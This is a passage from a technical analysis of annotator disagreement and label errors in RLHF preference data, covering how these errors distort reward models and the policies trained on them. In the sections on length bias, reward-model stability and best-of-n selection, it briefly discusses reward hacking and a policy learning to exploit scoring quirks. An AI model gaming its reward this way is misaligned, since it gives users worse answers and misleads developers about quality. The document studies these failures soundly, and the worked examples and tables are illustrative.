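- A **measurement artifact** comes from a failure of the process, such as a misunderstood task.
- A **genuine preference** reflects the annotator's values or tastes and tends to be stable.

They recommend four consistency tests, in which the annotator judges the same item at another time, in different words with the same meaning, or in reverse order, or judges different items that involve the same value. They interpret instability over time as a sign of non-attitudes and sensitivity to wording as a sign of constructed preferences. The tests can't detect an annotator who consistently misunderstands the criteria.

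Ghafouri and colleagues applied these ideas to two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot answers out of 100, they found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

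These proportions describe only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are overall. The classification also depended on whether the researchers thought the content could support a preference, which helps explain why every inconsistency on a greeting counted as a non-attitude.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. For prompts the researchers considered equivalent in meaning, 16.7% of 281 pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

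The main reported result is that removing highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority's harm classification on 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by about 13 points. According to the appendix, however, 13.19 points is the difference in mean rating between the more consistent half of annotators and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would shift the overall mean by only about half as much, if both halves gave equally many ratings.

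The 18.6% figure is also hard to reconcile with the appendix, where the majority classification flips on 17 prompts when only the more consistent annotators vote and on 11 when only the less consistent ones do. The figure may combine the two counts, since 28 is 18.6% of about 150 prompts, while 17 alone is 18.6% of about 91.

A bigger problem is how this analysis defines inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues divide the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected from random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who rates a mild self-harm prompt at 20 and a dangerous one at 90 may therefore look less consistent than someone who rates both at 90. Filtering on this measure could remove people who make careful distinctions and would tend to keep people who rate everything on a theme as harmful. This may partly explain why the "consistent" annotators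 gave higher harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

These experiments used single ratings of values and harm, not choices between two long texts. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable when one response is clearly better. Their tests are still useful for comparisons of long answers, but the rates of inconsistency may be quite different.

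### How common each cause is

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined pairs of chatbot responses on which annotators had split, using the datasets MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has four annotators per pair. HelpSteer2 has three to five, who scored each response separately from 1 to 5, so the researchers inferred preferences from the differences in score. They counted a pair as split if annotators preferred different responses, unless every annotator had either called a tie or expressed only a slight preference. By this definition, annotators split on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

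Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes.

| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
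| Refusals | One complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other faults in the response | 14% | 24% |

A pair can belong to several categories, so each column adds up to about 160%. The samples were small. The researchers developed the categories on 100 split pairs from each dataset, and three of them then classified 50 more from each, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

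They conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, not annotator error. The table doesn't establish this, because researchers assigned the causes by examining the pairs. If one response is seven times as long as the other, researchers might naturally attribute a split to "verbosity", but that could mean either that one annotator likes detail and another likes brevity, or that one of them gave up halfway through the long response. Asking the annotators to judge the pair again, with enough time to read it, would help distinguish these causes.

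The "errors" class is also ambiguous, because an annotator who overlooks a hallucination has made a label error, but one who notices it and considers it minor has not. The shares are most useful for deciding what to test first, which for ordinary chatbot answers would be length and format.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether standard reward models can tell split pairs from unanimous ones. A reward model could in principle give split pairs a smaller margin, so they trained Bradley–Terry models on each dataset and used small margins to look for pairs on which annotators had strongly disagreed. They scored this with AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen split pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair, which is 0.5 for guessing.

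The models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Training on every individual label didn't help, with scores of 0.44 and 0.49. On MultiPref, it reduced the models' average confidence on agreed pairs from 79% to 67%, so they became less confident overall without learning where people disagreed. Models that predict a spread of judgements did better.

Four labels per pair were apparently not enough for the models to reproduce the splits among annotators. A developer therefore can't rely on a small margin to find contested pairs, or assume that a large margin means most people agree.

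### Is disagreement noise or information?

The argument for treating disagreement as noise is that people often choose against their own standards. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* attributes unreliable labels to knowledge gaps, limited resources and cognitive biases, and links these labels to reward models that overvalue length and undervalue factual correctness. It proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry model for how likely each annotator's label is to match their true preference, and reports that the resulting reward models value factuality more.

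This argument holds even if annotators want different answers. If an annotator cares about accuracy but misses a wrong dose, recording the label as a legitimate perspective misrepresents the annotator and trains the model on an error. The corrections in *ToxiREX* show that people accept some of their labels as mistakes when they look again.

The case that disagreement carries information is strongest when expert annotators read carefully and still disagree in predictable ways. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to mental health prompts, using a shared rubric they had calibrated beforehand. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that reflects differences between the responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm,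 where one would expect psychiatrists to take the most care.

In interviews, the psychiatrists described coherent but incompatible approaches. One prioritized safety, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural context. Averaging their ratings could produce a response that none of them would endorse. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) likewise treats expert disagreement as something researchers should study, not just a data-cleaning problem.

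Jafari and colleagues' study has only three raters, though, and Wu's experiment is a reason for caution about explanations given afterwards. Average ratings differed between psychiatrists by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Some of this difference may be because some psychiatrists are stricter than others. That wouldn't affect a comparison, because a rater who marks both responses down by the same amount still ranks them in the same order. It would be useful to have the same psychiatrists compare pairs of these responses.

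Some evidence suggests that annotators can disagree with one another while each stays consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, people who rated the same pair again, after a long delay and in reverse order, never changed their rating by more than one point out of five. Agreement between annotators was low, with an alpha of 0.373 for overall similarity. Stable personal standards would produce this pattern, though one point is a fairly large change on such a short scale, and judging similarity isn't the same as having a preference.

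Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue instead in *Hidden Consensus* that several answers can be valid at once. Twenty Malaysian participants judged whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, with three people per prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two responses, which recording only one winner per prompt would hide.

However, participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. The observed 79% is therefore not evidence of distinct cultural perspectives, although the participants' written reasons might be. The 79% does suggest that forcing people to pick a winner can create disagreements between annotators who would be satisfied with either answer.

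What counts as noise also depends on why the developer is asking. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotation as extension, evidence and authority. These terms seem to mean that annotators extend the developer's own judgement, provide evidence about some fact, or exercise a right to help decide how the model behaves. If they are there to apply the developer's guidelines, an answer that departs from the guidelines is an error, even if it is sincere. If they are estimating whether a medical claim is true, averaging their answers makes sense as long as their mistakes are independent. But if they represent the people who will live with the model's behaviour, the developer needs a reason beyond statistical convenience to let a majority outvote a minority.

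Neither side has shown that its explanation, noise or lasting differences between annotators, covers most disagreements over long texts. Noise seems more plausible for factual answers, where annotators would often change their minds if they noticed an error. Lasting differences probably explain more of the disagreements over stories or sensitive advice. A developer's dataset will usually contain both kinds of disagreement.

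### One pair, two explanations

Of the two 600-word answers about type 2 diabetes discussed earlier, answer A is more complete and answer B is easier to follow. Twelve annotators, told only to choose the better answer, split seven to five in favour of A.

Now suppose this happens in two different situations. In one, B gives a wrong dose in its fifth paragraph. In the other, both answers are accurate. The labels are identical, but the tests might give these invented results:

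| Test | B has a wrong dose | Both are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 7 A, 5 B | 7 A, 5 B |
| Same choice a week later, with the order reversed | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Say A is more complete and B is clearer | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Say A is more accurate | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Choice after a verified note on the dose | 10 A, 2 B | 7 A, 5 B |
| Choice when told to put accuracy first | 11 A, 1 B | 7 A, 5 B |
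| Choice when told to put accuracy first, then clarity | 11 A, 1 B | 2 A, 10 B |

Three of the five annotators who chose B switch once they know that the dose in the fifth paragraph is wrong, so their original labels were mistakes. To find out why they made them, the developer could ask them to check that paragraph before telling them what is wrong. Those who then spot the error had probably skimmed the paragraph, while those who still can't see it lack the knowledge to recognize it. More reading time would help the skimmers, and a reference or an expert would help the others.

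The other two annotators already knew the dose was wrong. One had assumed that clarity mattered most, and changes their label when the instructions put accuracy first. The other still prefers B, perhaps because a doctor would set the dose anyway. Re-reading won't change that label, so the developer has to decide whether to overrule it.

When both answers are accurate, almost everyone repeats their first choice, and everyone agrees about what each answer does well. The note changes nothing, which suggests that annotators in the other situation were responding to the error, not just the interruption. Putting clarity ahead of completeness then leads five people to switch from A to B. The larger majority reflects the developer's decision about what patients need, so the original seven-to-five split was a better record of what the annotators thought.

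A developer should run these tests on the majority as well as the minority. In the wrong-dose case, only five of the twelve annotators said A was more accurate, and two of those five chose B. So three of the seven who chose A had noticed the wrong dose. The other four labeled the pair correctly but missed the error. A developer who reviewed only the minority would have found three careless or uninformed annotators when there were seven.

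## Estimating what label errors do to the reward model

How much label errors harm a reward model depends mostly on whether they are random or lean in one direction. A developer who knows only that 20% of labels are wrong therefore can't tell how much worse the model will be. Random errors make the model less confident and waste labels. When many annotators make the same kind of error, the model learns that error, and more labels of the same kind won't correct it.

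### Random errors shrink the margin

Suppose careful readers would prefer answer A to answer B with probability *p*, and each label independently comes out reversed with probability *e*, the flip rate. The recorded winner is A either when a reader prefers A and the label is right, or when a reader prefers B and the label is wrong:

$$p_{\text{obs}} = (1-e)p + e(1-p) = (1-2e)p + e$$

Suppose that without errors, labelers would prefer text A to text B with probability *p* = 0.9, and that each label is flipped with probability *e* = 0.2. A then wins 74% of the labels instead of 90%. The Bradley–Terry margin, which is the log of the odds, falls from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. In general, if *p*_obs is A's share of the observed labels, *p*_obs − ½ = (1 − 2*e*)(*p* − ½), so errors don't change which text the majority prefers as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

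Label errors shrink large margins more than small ones. At a flip rate of 20%, a true margin of 1 becomes 0.57, a margin of 2 becomes 0.99 and a margin of 4 becomes 1.32. The reduced margin cannot exceed 1.39, because even a pair on which all careful readers agree will get contrary labels 20% of the time.

This uneven shrinkage can change the order of texts that annotators never compared directly. Suppose story X truly scores 4 points above story Z, and annotators compare the two directly. Story Y truly scores 3 points above Z, but annotators compare Y only with a middling story M, 1.5 points below it, and then compare M with Z. After the flips, the fitted scores put X 1.3 points above Z. They put Y 0.8 points above M and M 0.8 points above Z, so Y is 1.6 points above Z and ranks over X. A real reward model has to fit thousands of other pairs with the same parameters, so it's unclear how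 often this happens.

Flips also increase the number of labels needed. On a close pair, they barely change the random variation in the vote share, but they multiply the share's expected distance from 50% by 1 − 2*e*. Keeping the same precision therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many labels.

| Flip rate | Labels needed, relative to error-free labels |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times |
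| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |

Cutting the error rate from 20% to 10% therefore justifies paying up to 1.8 times as much per label. The Allen Institute paid its experts $8 per pair, so the maximum at that rate would be about $14. The table understates how many extra labels clear pairs need. Estimating a true preference of 90% with the same precision takes 5.9 times as many labels at a flip rate of 20% as it does with error-free labels, though developers usually care more about which text is preferred than by exactly how much.

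These estimates assume that the contrary labels are errors. If 26% of careful readers really prefer B, then 1.05 is the correct margin, and raising it to 2.20 would overstate how much readers agree.

### Shared errors teach a false preference

Now suppose that 30% of judgements go to the longer text regardless of quality, perhaps because tired annotators take length as a sign of effort. The other 70% favour the better text 80% of the time. The better text then wins 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 86% of labels when it is the longer one and 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% when it is the shorter one.

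| Judgements decided by length | Better text wins when longer | Better text wins when shorter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 30% | 86% | 56% |
| 50% | 90% | 40% |

A Bradley–Terry model can fit these labels by giving points for quality and a bonus for length. When length decides 30% of judgements, quality plus the bonus must equal ln(0.86/0.14) = 1.82 for pairs where the better text is longer, and quality minus the bonus must equal ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.24 for pairs where it is shorter. The model therefore gives 1.03 points for being better and 0.79 for being longer. When length decides 50% of judgements, the bonus grows to 1.30 and the points for quality fall to 0.90, so the model scores a longer, worse text above a shorter, better one.

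The order reverses once length decides more than 37.5% of judgements. For pairs closer in quality, it reverses at a lower percentage. If careful judgement favours the better text only 65% of the time, the order reverses even when length decides 30% of judgements, because the better text then wins 45.5% of labels when it is shorter.

As with other shared biases, agreement rates would not reveal the problem. If the better text is longer in half the pairs, a 30% length bias leaves 71% of labels favouring the better text, and two annotators agree on about 63% of pairs. If random errors led to the same 71%, the annotators would agree on only 59%. Collecting more of the biased labels would only make the estimate of the length bonus more precise.

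Trained reward models do show this kind of bias. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, trained a standard Bradley–Terry model on 40,000 pairs and tested it on RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs with a known winner. In the hard part, the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted. The model picked the better answer 33.6% of the time in the hard part and 76.4% in the easy part. Its scores had a correlation of 0.488 with answer length.

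Random label flips can't explain an accuracy of 33.6%, because they pull accuracy towards 50% but not below it. The cause must be systematic, though it isn't necessarily annotator error. For example, longer answers may really have been better in the training data, and the model may have learned to use length as a shortcut.

Duan and colleagues' own method cut the correlation with length to 0.123, but accuracy on the hard part rose by only 2.7 points. Their model still ranked the worse answer higher most of the time, so a low correlation with length is weak evidence that a model's length bias is gone.

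### Flipping labels on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of random errors by reversing some labels before training. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) did this in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, using four public datasets and four base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a public test covering chat, safety and reasoning.

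They conclude that accuracy is unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are reversed, but with 30% reversed, their models kept only 78.9% to 95.4% of their peak accuracy on held-out pairs. Guessing already gives 50% accuracy, so these percentages understate the loss. If peak accuracy were 70%, a model that kept 95.4% of it would have lost about a sixth of its advantage over guessing, and one that kept 78.9% about three quarters.

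We can check these losses against the formula for effective dataset size, by which a dataset with a flip rate of 30% should be worth about 16% of its full size. Shen and colleagues found that models needed 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, to reach 95% of their full accuracy. Together these figures suggest a loss of roughly 5%, but the four models lost between 7% and 21%.

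The formula is only accurate for close pairs, which may explain some of the gap. Models may also memorise individual wrong labels instead of averaging them out. The biggest loss was in a 7-billion-parameter model, which has plenty of capacity to memorise. However, the smallest loss was in a chat version of the same model, which its developers had already trained on part of HH-RLHF.

#### Why the order can survive when confidence does not

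Accuracy only records which answer gets the higher score, so it can stay almost constant while the margins between scores shrink towards zero. As Shen and colleagues reversed more labels, accuracy barely changed but the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%.

They also measured calibration error by grouping predictions with similar probabilities and comparing each group's average predicted probability that an answer wins with how often it does. With 30% of labels reversed in UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4 ratings, calibration error on RewardBench fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

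Wrong labels can reduce a reward model's calibration error without making the model better. The original model was overconfident, so shrinking its predictions toward 50% brought them closer to its actual accuracy. If a model predicts 95% on pairs where it is right 75% of the time, its error is 20 points. A flip rate of 30% would shrink that prediction to 68%, which reduces the error to 7 points. If the original prediction had been accurate, the same shrinkage would have made it worse. A model that always predicts 50% has no calibration error on this measure, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, but it is useless for ranking answers.

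#### More labels can compensate for random flips

Duan and colleagues measured how the damage depends on dataset size. They trained Bradley–Terry models on 40,000 or 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference data, using either the original labels or labels with 25% of pairs reversed. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs and on RewardBench.

| Base model | Training pairs | Held-out: original | Held-out: 25% reversed | RewardBench: original | RewardBench: 25% reversed |
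|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 68.8% | 66.0% | 64.5% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 72.1% | 69.5% | 68.2% | 67.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40,000 | 74.5% | 71.2% | 75.7% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 400,000 | 76.6% | 74.5% | 77.5% | 76.4% |

On RewardBench, Gemma 2 2B lost 8.2 points with the smaller dataset but only 1.1 with the larger one. On held-out pairs, 400,000 labels with a quarter reversed were about as good as 40,000 original labels. The formula predicts that four times as many labels would be enough, so it again seems to underestimate somewhat how many are needed. But the differences are small, and Duan and colleagues give no error bars for them.

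At $8 each, 400,000 comparisons of long texts would cost $3.2 million, which few developers can afford. The rows for 40,000 pairs are therefore more relevant, though even 40,000 is more than most projects could collect from experts.

#### Random labels on a scale of strength

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used HelpSteer2 labels that record which answer the annotator preferred and how strongly. The scale has seven levels, from "significantly worse" through a tie to "significantly better". They replaced some labels with a level drawn at random, then trained Llama-3.1-8B as a reward model on the resulting data.

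| Labels replaced at random | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

The score of 0.757 with half the labels random reflects a label error rate well below 50%, because a random label is often right. Of the seven levels a label can take, three favour the original winner, three favour the loser and one is a tie. Replacing half the labels therefore reverses only about 21% of preferences and turns another 7% into ties. The resulting drop of 8.6 points is close to the 8.2 points that Gemma 2 2B lost with 25% of 40,000 pairs reversed.

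Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic shift noise, and found little effect even when it changed every label. RewardBench scores stayed between 0.808 and 0.846. They take this as evidence that their method absorbs systematic bias, but each label moved one level up or down with equal probability, so the changes had no overall direction. A one-level shift also can't reverse a preference, since "slightly better" becomes either "better" or a tie. A bias towards longer answers, which pushes labels in one direction and does reverse them, could have a very different effect.

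### How human mistakes differ from random flips

Annotators are more likely to choose wrongly when two answers are close or when the decisive flaw is hard to find. Suppose half of the pairs are clear and annotators never err on them, while the other half are close and annotators err on 40% of them. The average error rate is 20%, as in the earlier example, but the developer now needs no extra labels for the clear pairs and 25 times as many for the close ones, rather than 2.8 times as many for every pair.

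Oversights can also remove a quality from the labels almost entirely. In the diabetes example, five of twelve annotators noticed the wrong dose in the fifth paragraph. If only one annotator in ten noticed such errors, and the rest chose the answer that was easier to read, the reward model would learn that wrong doses hardly matter. Random flips would weaken the penalties for wrong doses and bad grammar by the same proportion, but human errors could nearly eliminate the penalty for wrong doses while leaving the one for bad grammar intact.

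The published experiments also add flips to labels that already contain errors. If 17% of the original labels are wrong and the researcher reverses a random 25% of all labels, the total error rate is 0.17 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.17 × 0.25, or 33.5%. The "clean" row in these tables still includes the original errors, so it doesn't estimate what error-free labels would achieve.

Test labels contain errors too, which limits the accuracy any model can reach on them. If the test and training labels share a bias, learning that bias can raise the model's measured accuracy.

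None of these experiments is a good guide to texts of several pages. Shen and colleagues removed every example longer than 512 tokens, and Duan and colleagues limited inputs to 1,024 tokens in these runs. Either limit would exclude a typical research report and the annotation problems that come with it.

A more realistic experiment would use errors that people make. One group of annotators could judge a set of long pairs under normal time pressure, and another could judge the same pairs with ample time and a reference for checking facts. The developer would train one reward model on each set of labels, and a third on the careful labels after flipping enough of them at random to match the error rate of the hurried labels. The developer would then evaluate all three models on a test set with careful labels. If the model trained on hurried labels did worse than the one trained on random flips,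 the difference would measure how much harm the pattern of human errors adds to that caused by the error rate alone.

A developer can also estimate the effect of label errors without new annotation by training two reward models on altered copies of the data. In the first copy, 10% of labels are reversed at random. In the second, the same number are reversed, but only where the shorter text won. How much more the second model prefers longer texts would show how sensitive the reward model is to a bias that annotators share.

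### Flagged labels are not an error count

Some researchers estimate the error rate of an existing dataset without asking anyone to judge the texts again. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a software library that looks for labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Items | Share flagged |
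|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues call these figures estimated noise ratios. The 321,600 items in the fourth row are probably single answers rather than comparisons, in which case 39% is not the share of HH-RLHF's comparisons that annotators got wrong. HH-RLHF's training set contains 160,800 pairs, exactly half the number of items. Pan and colleagues' method also works on single answers with a label each, so they seem to have split every pair into an answer marked "chosen" and an answer marked "rejected".

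Even perfect comparison labels would look noisy when applied to answers one at a time. An answer's label depends on its rival as well as its own quality, so a good answer can be labeled "rejected" and a poor one "chosen". Suppose each pair contains two answers drawn independently from the same range of quality, and the better one always wins. An answer at the 70th percentile then wins 70% of the time. The best possible classifier that sees one answer at a time would predict "chosen" for everything above the median and would still contradict 25% of the labels, even though every label is correct. The figure is higher if some prompts get better answers than others. In the simple case, adding a 17% labeling error rate raises it to 33.5%.

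Cleanlab doesn't flag every label that a classifier contradicts, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with the 38.97%. They do show that much of the 38.97% could come from splitting the pairs. The other rows fit this explanation. The three datasets with low shares have ratings of individual answers, which a classifier can predict without seeing another answer. SHP consists of comparisons inferred from Reddit votes, and its 47.77% is close to what guessing would produce.

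Flagging whole pairs would avoid this problem but not others. A flag means that a model found the label surprising, and there are several reasons for that besides a label error:

- The annotator noticed a flaw that the model can't detect, such as a wrong dose.
- The annotator belongs to a minority with different but settled priorities.
- The two answers are so close that either label is reasonable.

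A model trained on the labels learns the errors that many annotators share, so it won't flag them. In the earlier example where length decides 50% of judgements, a shorter but better text wins only 40% of labels. The model would flag those 40% as errors although they are correct, and a developer who deleted them would strengthen the length bias.

Pan and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. Their training method leaves out the share of data that Cleanlab estimates to be noisy, and they warn that it may fail when errors resemble a genuine pattern. They tested it on the three datasets with few flags, after artificially flipping some of the answers. On HH-RLHF, the same rule would discard 39% of the answers.

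Flags are still useful for deciding which labels to check. The developer can draw 200 flagged pairs and 200 unflagged ones, mix them, and give them to careful annotators who see neither the flag nor the original label. If the annotators find errors in 40% of the flagged pairs and 10% of the unflagged ones, and 39% of the dataset is flagged, the overall error rate is 0.39 × 0.40 + 0.61 × 0.10, or about 22%. Checking only the flagged pairs would miss more than a quarter of the errors.

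### Would the same data produce the same scores again?

Label errors also make a reward model less stable under retraining. Suppose a pair has a true margin of 0.4, and the fitted margin varies with a standard deviation of 0.2 from one sample of labels to the next. A reward model trained on error-free labels would put the wrong answer first about 2% of the time. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the margin shrinks to 0.24 but the variation stays roughly the same, so the model would put the wrong answer first about 12% of the time. Two models trained on separate samples would then disagree about this pair 20% of the time, up from 4%.

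Published work rarely reports this kind of disagreement, but Afsharrad and colleagues' results contain some indirect evidence of it. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, their model scored 0.619 when half the labels were random and 0.724 when three quarters were. It scored 0.726 when 75% of the labels were shifted by one level and 0.881 when all were. More noise is unlikely to have improved the model, so accuracy on this part of the test probably varies by ten points or more between training runs.

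They also give two sets of RM-Bench results for their model trained on the original labels, perhaps because they trained one version for eight passes through the data and the other for five. Overall accuracy is almost the same, at 65.1% and 65.4%, but accuracy on the hard part, where style favours the worse answer, is 48.7% in one set and 41.8% in the other.

Averaging several models reduces random variation, but the gain can be small. Duan and colleagues compared single Bradley–Terry models with the average of three trained from different seeds. Averaging raised accuracy on held-out pairs by 0.3 to 1.1 points. It would probably have helped more if the three models had made mostly different mistakes, so they more likely made the same ones, which averaging doesn't remove. Retraining doesn't reveal these shared mistakes either, because they appear again in each new model.

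Duan and colleagues also checked whether their own model, which builds its score from separate factors, finds the same factors each time. They say it recovered seven kinds of factor in all settings, including one for safety refusals, but in their table three of the seven are missing from one of the two repeat runs. Similar factors also don't guarantee similar scores.

A developer can measure retraining stability directly by training five models with different seeds on the same labels, and another five on resampled sets of prompts. All ten score the same few thousand pairs. The most useful result is how often two models rank a pair differently, because raw scores from different models have no common zero. If models trained on resampled prompts disagree much more than those that differ only in seed, more or better labels should help. If the seed accounts for most of the disagreement, the developer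 should look at the training procedure first.

### Does rewording change the score?

In *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023), Lingfeng Shen and colleagues tested how consistently reward models score answers. They built pairs of instructions that share most of their wording but need different answers. A consistent reward model should score each answer higher with its own instruction than with the other one. Standard reward models did far worse at this than people.

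That test measures whether a model's scores respond to small changes that matter, whereas input stability concerns changes that don't. A model could fail on both, for example if its scores depend on an answer's tone but not on whether the answer addresses the question.

RM-Bench comes closer to testing input stability because it presents answers in different styles. Duan and colleagues' Bradley–Terry model was 43 points less accurate when style favoured the worse answer than in the easy part. The gap was 44 points for Afsharrad and colleagues' larger model with the original labels. RM-Bench doesn't test rewording alone, since a more detailed version of an answer may also be more useful. But if a reward model can usually identify the better answer, length and formatting shouldn't make it choose the worse one more than half the time.

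Random label errors don't seem to be the main cause. In Afsharrad and colleagues' experiment, the gap between the easy and hard parts didn't increase steadily with the share of random labels. It was 43 points with 25% of labels random, 54 with 50% and 36 with 75%. This fits the length example, where the bonus came from judgements that were biased in the same direction.

Random label errors can still make a given amount of instability more harmful by shrinking the score gap between better and worse answers. Suppose rewording an answer typically moves its score by 0.5. That rarely changes which answer scores higher if the better one leads by 2.20, but it does so more often if label errors have reduced the lead to 1.05 and rewording still moves the score by 0.5.

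To measure input stability, a developer can take a few hundred long answers and write five versions of each by swapping synonyms, reordering sentences or changing headings. Annotators should confirm that each version keeps the facts and quality of the original, because an automatic paraphrase of a long medical answer can drop a warning. The developer then compares how much scores vary between versions of one answer with the typical score gap between two competing answers. The developer should also record which edits consistently raise the score, because the policy can learn to exploit them, whereas inconsistent score changes mostly add noise to the reward.

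## Following label errors into reinforcement learning

With enough training pairs, reversing a quarter of the labels can lower a reward model's accuracy by as little as one to three points. The policy trained against it can degrade much more, because accuracy is an average over pairs, while reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards the texts with the highest scores, and many of those score highly because the reward model overrates them.

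### Selection favours overrated texts

The effect appears even without reinforcement learning. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and an error, which are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 above average. Its expected quality *q*, given its score *s*, is

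$$E[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\, s = \frac{s}{2}$$

where σ_q and σ_e are the standard deviations of quality and error. The chosen text is therefore only 1.25 standard deviations better than average, and the other 1.25 is error. Choosing from the same 16 answers with error-free scores would have gained 1.77.

This reward model would rank 75% of random pairs correctly, which isn't unusually bad. InstructGPT's reward model matched about 72% of its annotators' labels, which were imperfect.

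True quality keeps rising in this example, but more slowly than the score. For quality to fall, the errors must follow a different pattern. Suppose a reward model scores 99% of texts perfectly but gives the other 1%, chosen at random, 10 points too many. It would still rank 99% of random pairs correctly.

| Answers per prompt | Normal errors: winner's score | Normal errors: winner's quality | Rare large errors: winner's quality |
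|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.83 |

With 16 answers, there is a 15% chance that at least one is badly overrated. With 256, the chance is 92%, and the overrated answer wins almost regardless of its quality.

Reinforcement learning can select much more strongly than this. If training fully maximised the reward minus the KL penalty, the policy would be

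$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With β at 0.05, as in OpenAI's summarization project, small differences in score have large effects. In the diabetes example, annotators split seven to five, which gives answer A a margin of ln(7/5) = 0.34. At the optimum, the ratio of answer A's probability to answer B's would be about 840 times its starting value. The policy would almost never write answer B, the clearer one, though five of the twelve readers preferred it. PPO stops well short of this optimum but moves in the same direction, so optimisation can nearly erase a legitimate disagreement that the reward model recorded correctly.

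The formula also suggests that errors do more harm when they reverse the order of two texts or give a few texts very high scores than when they shrink all margins uniformly, as random flips do. With β this small, a margin of 1.05 leads to almost the same policy as a margin of 2.20.

### What a long text adds

The reward model scores an answer only once it is finished, but PPO has to decide which of its hundreds of tokens to make more likely. It uses another network, the value model, to predict the final score from the unfinished text. If *V_t* is the prediction before token *t* and *r_t* is any reward given at that token, the surprise at each token and the resulting credit are

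$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}$$

A common choice is γ = 1 and λ = 0.95. If the final score differs from the value model's prediction, 36% of that difference reaches the token 20 positions earlier, and 0.6% reaches the token 100 positions earlier. The opening paragraphs of a 600-word answer therefore get almost no direct training signal from the final score. Their signal depends on the value model, which was trained on the same faulty scores.

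Setting λ to 1 applies the final prediction error equally to every token. If a wrong dose in the fifth paragraph lowers the score, PPO then also makes the four correct paragraphs before it less likely. These misplaced penalties and rewards average out over many answers, but longer texts require more answers for this to happen. Suppose six paragraphs contribute equally and independently to quality, and scoring errors vary as much as quality does. One paragraph then explains only a twelfth of the variation in scores. Scoring each sentence separately would ease the problem but would also change what annotators have to judge.

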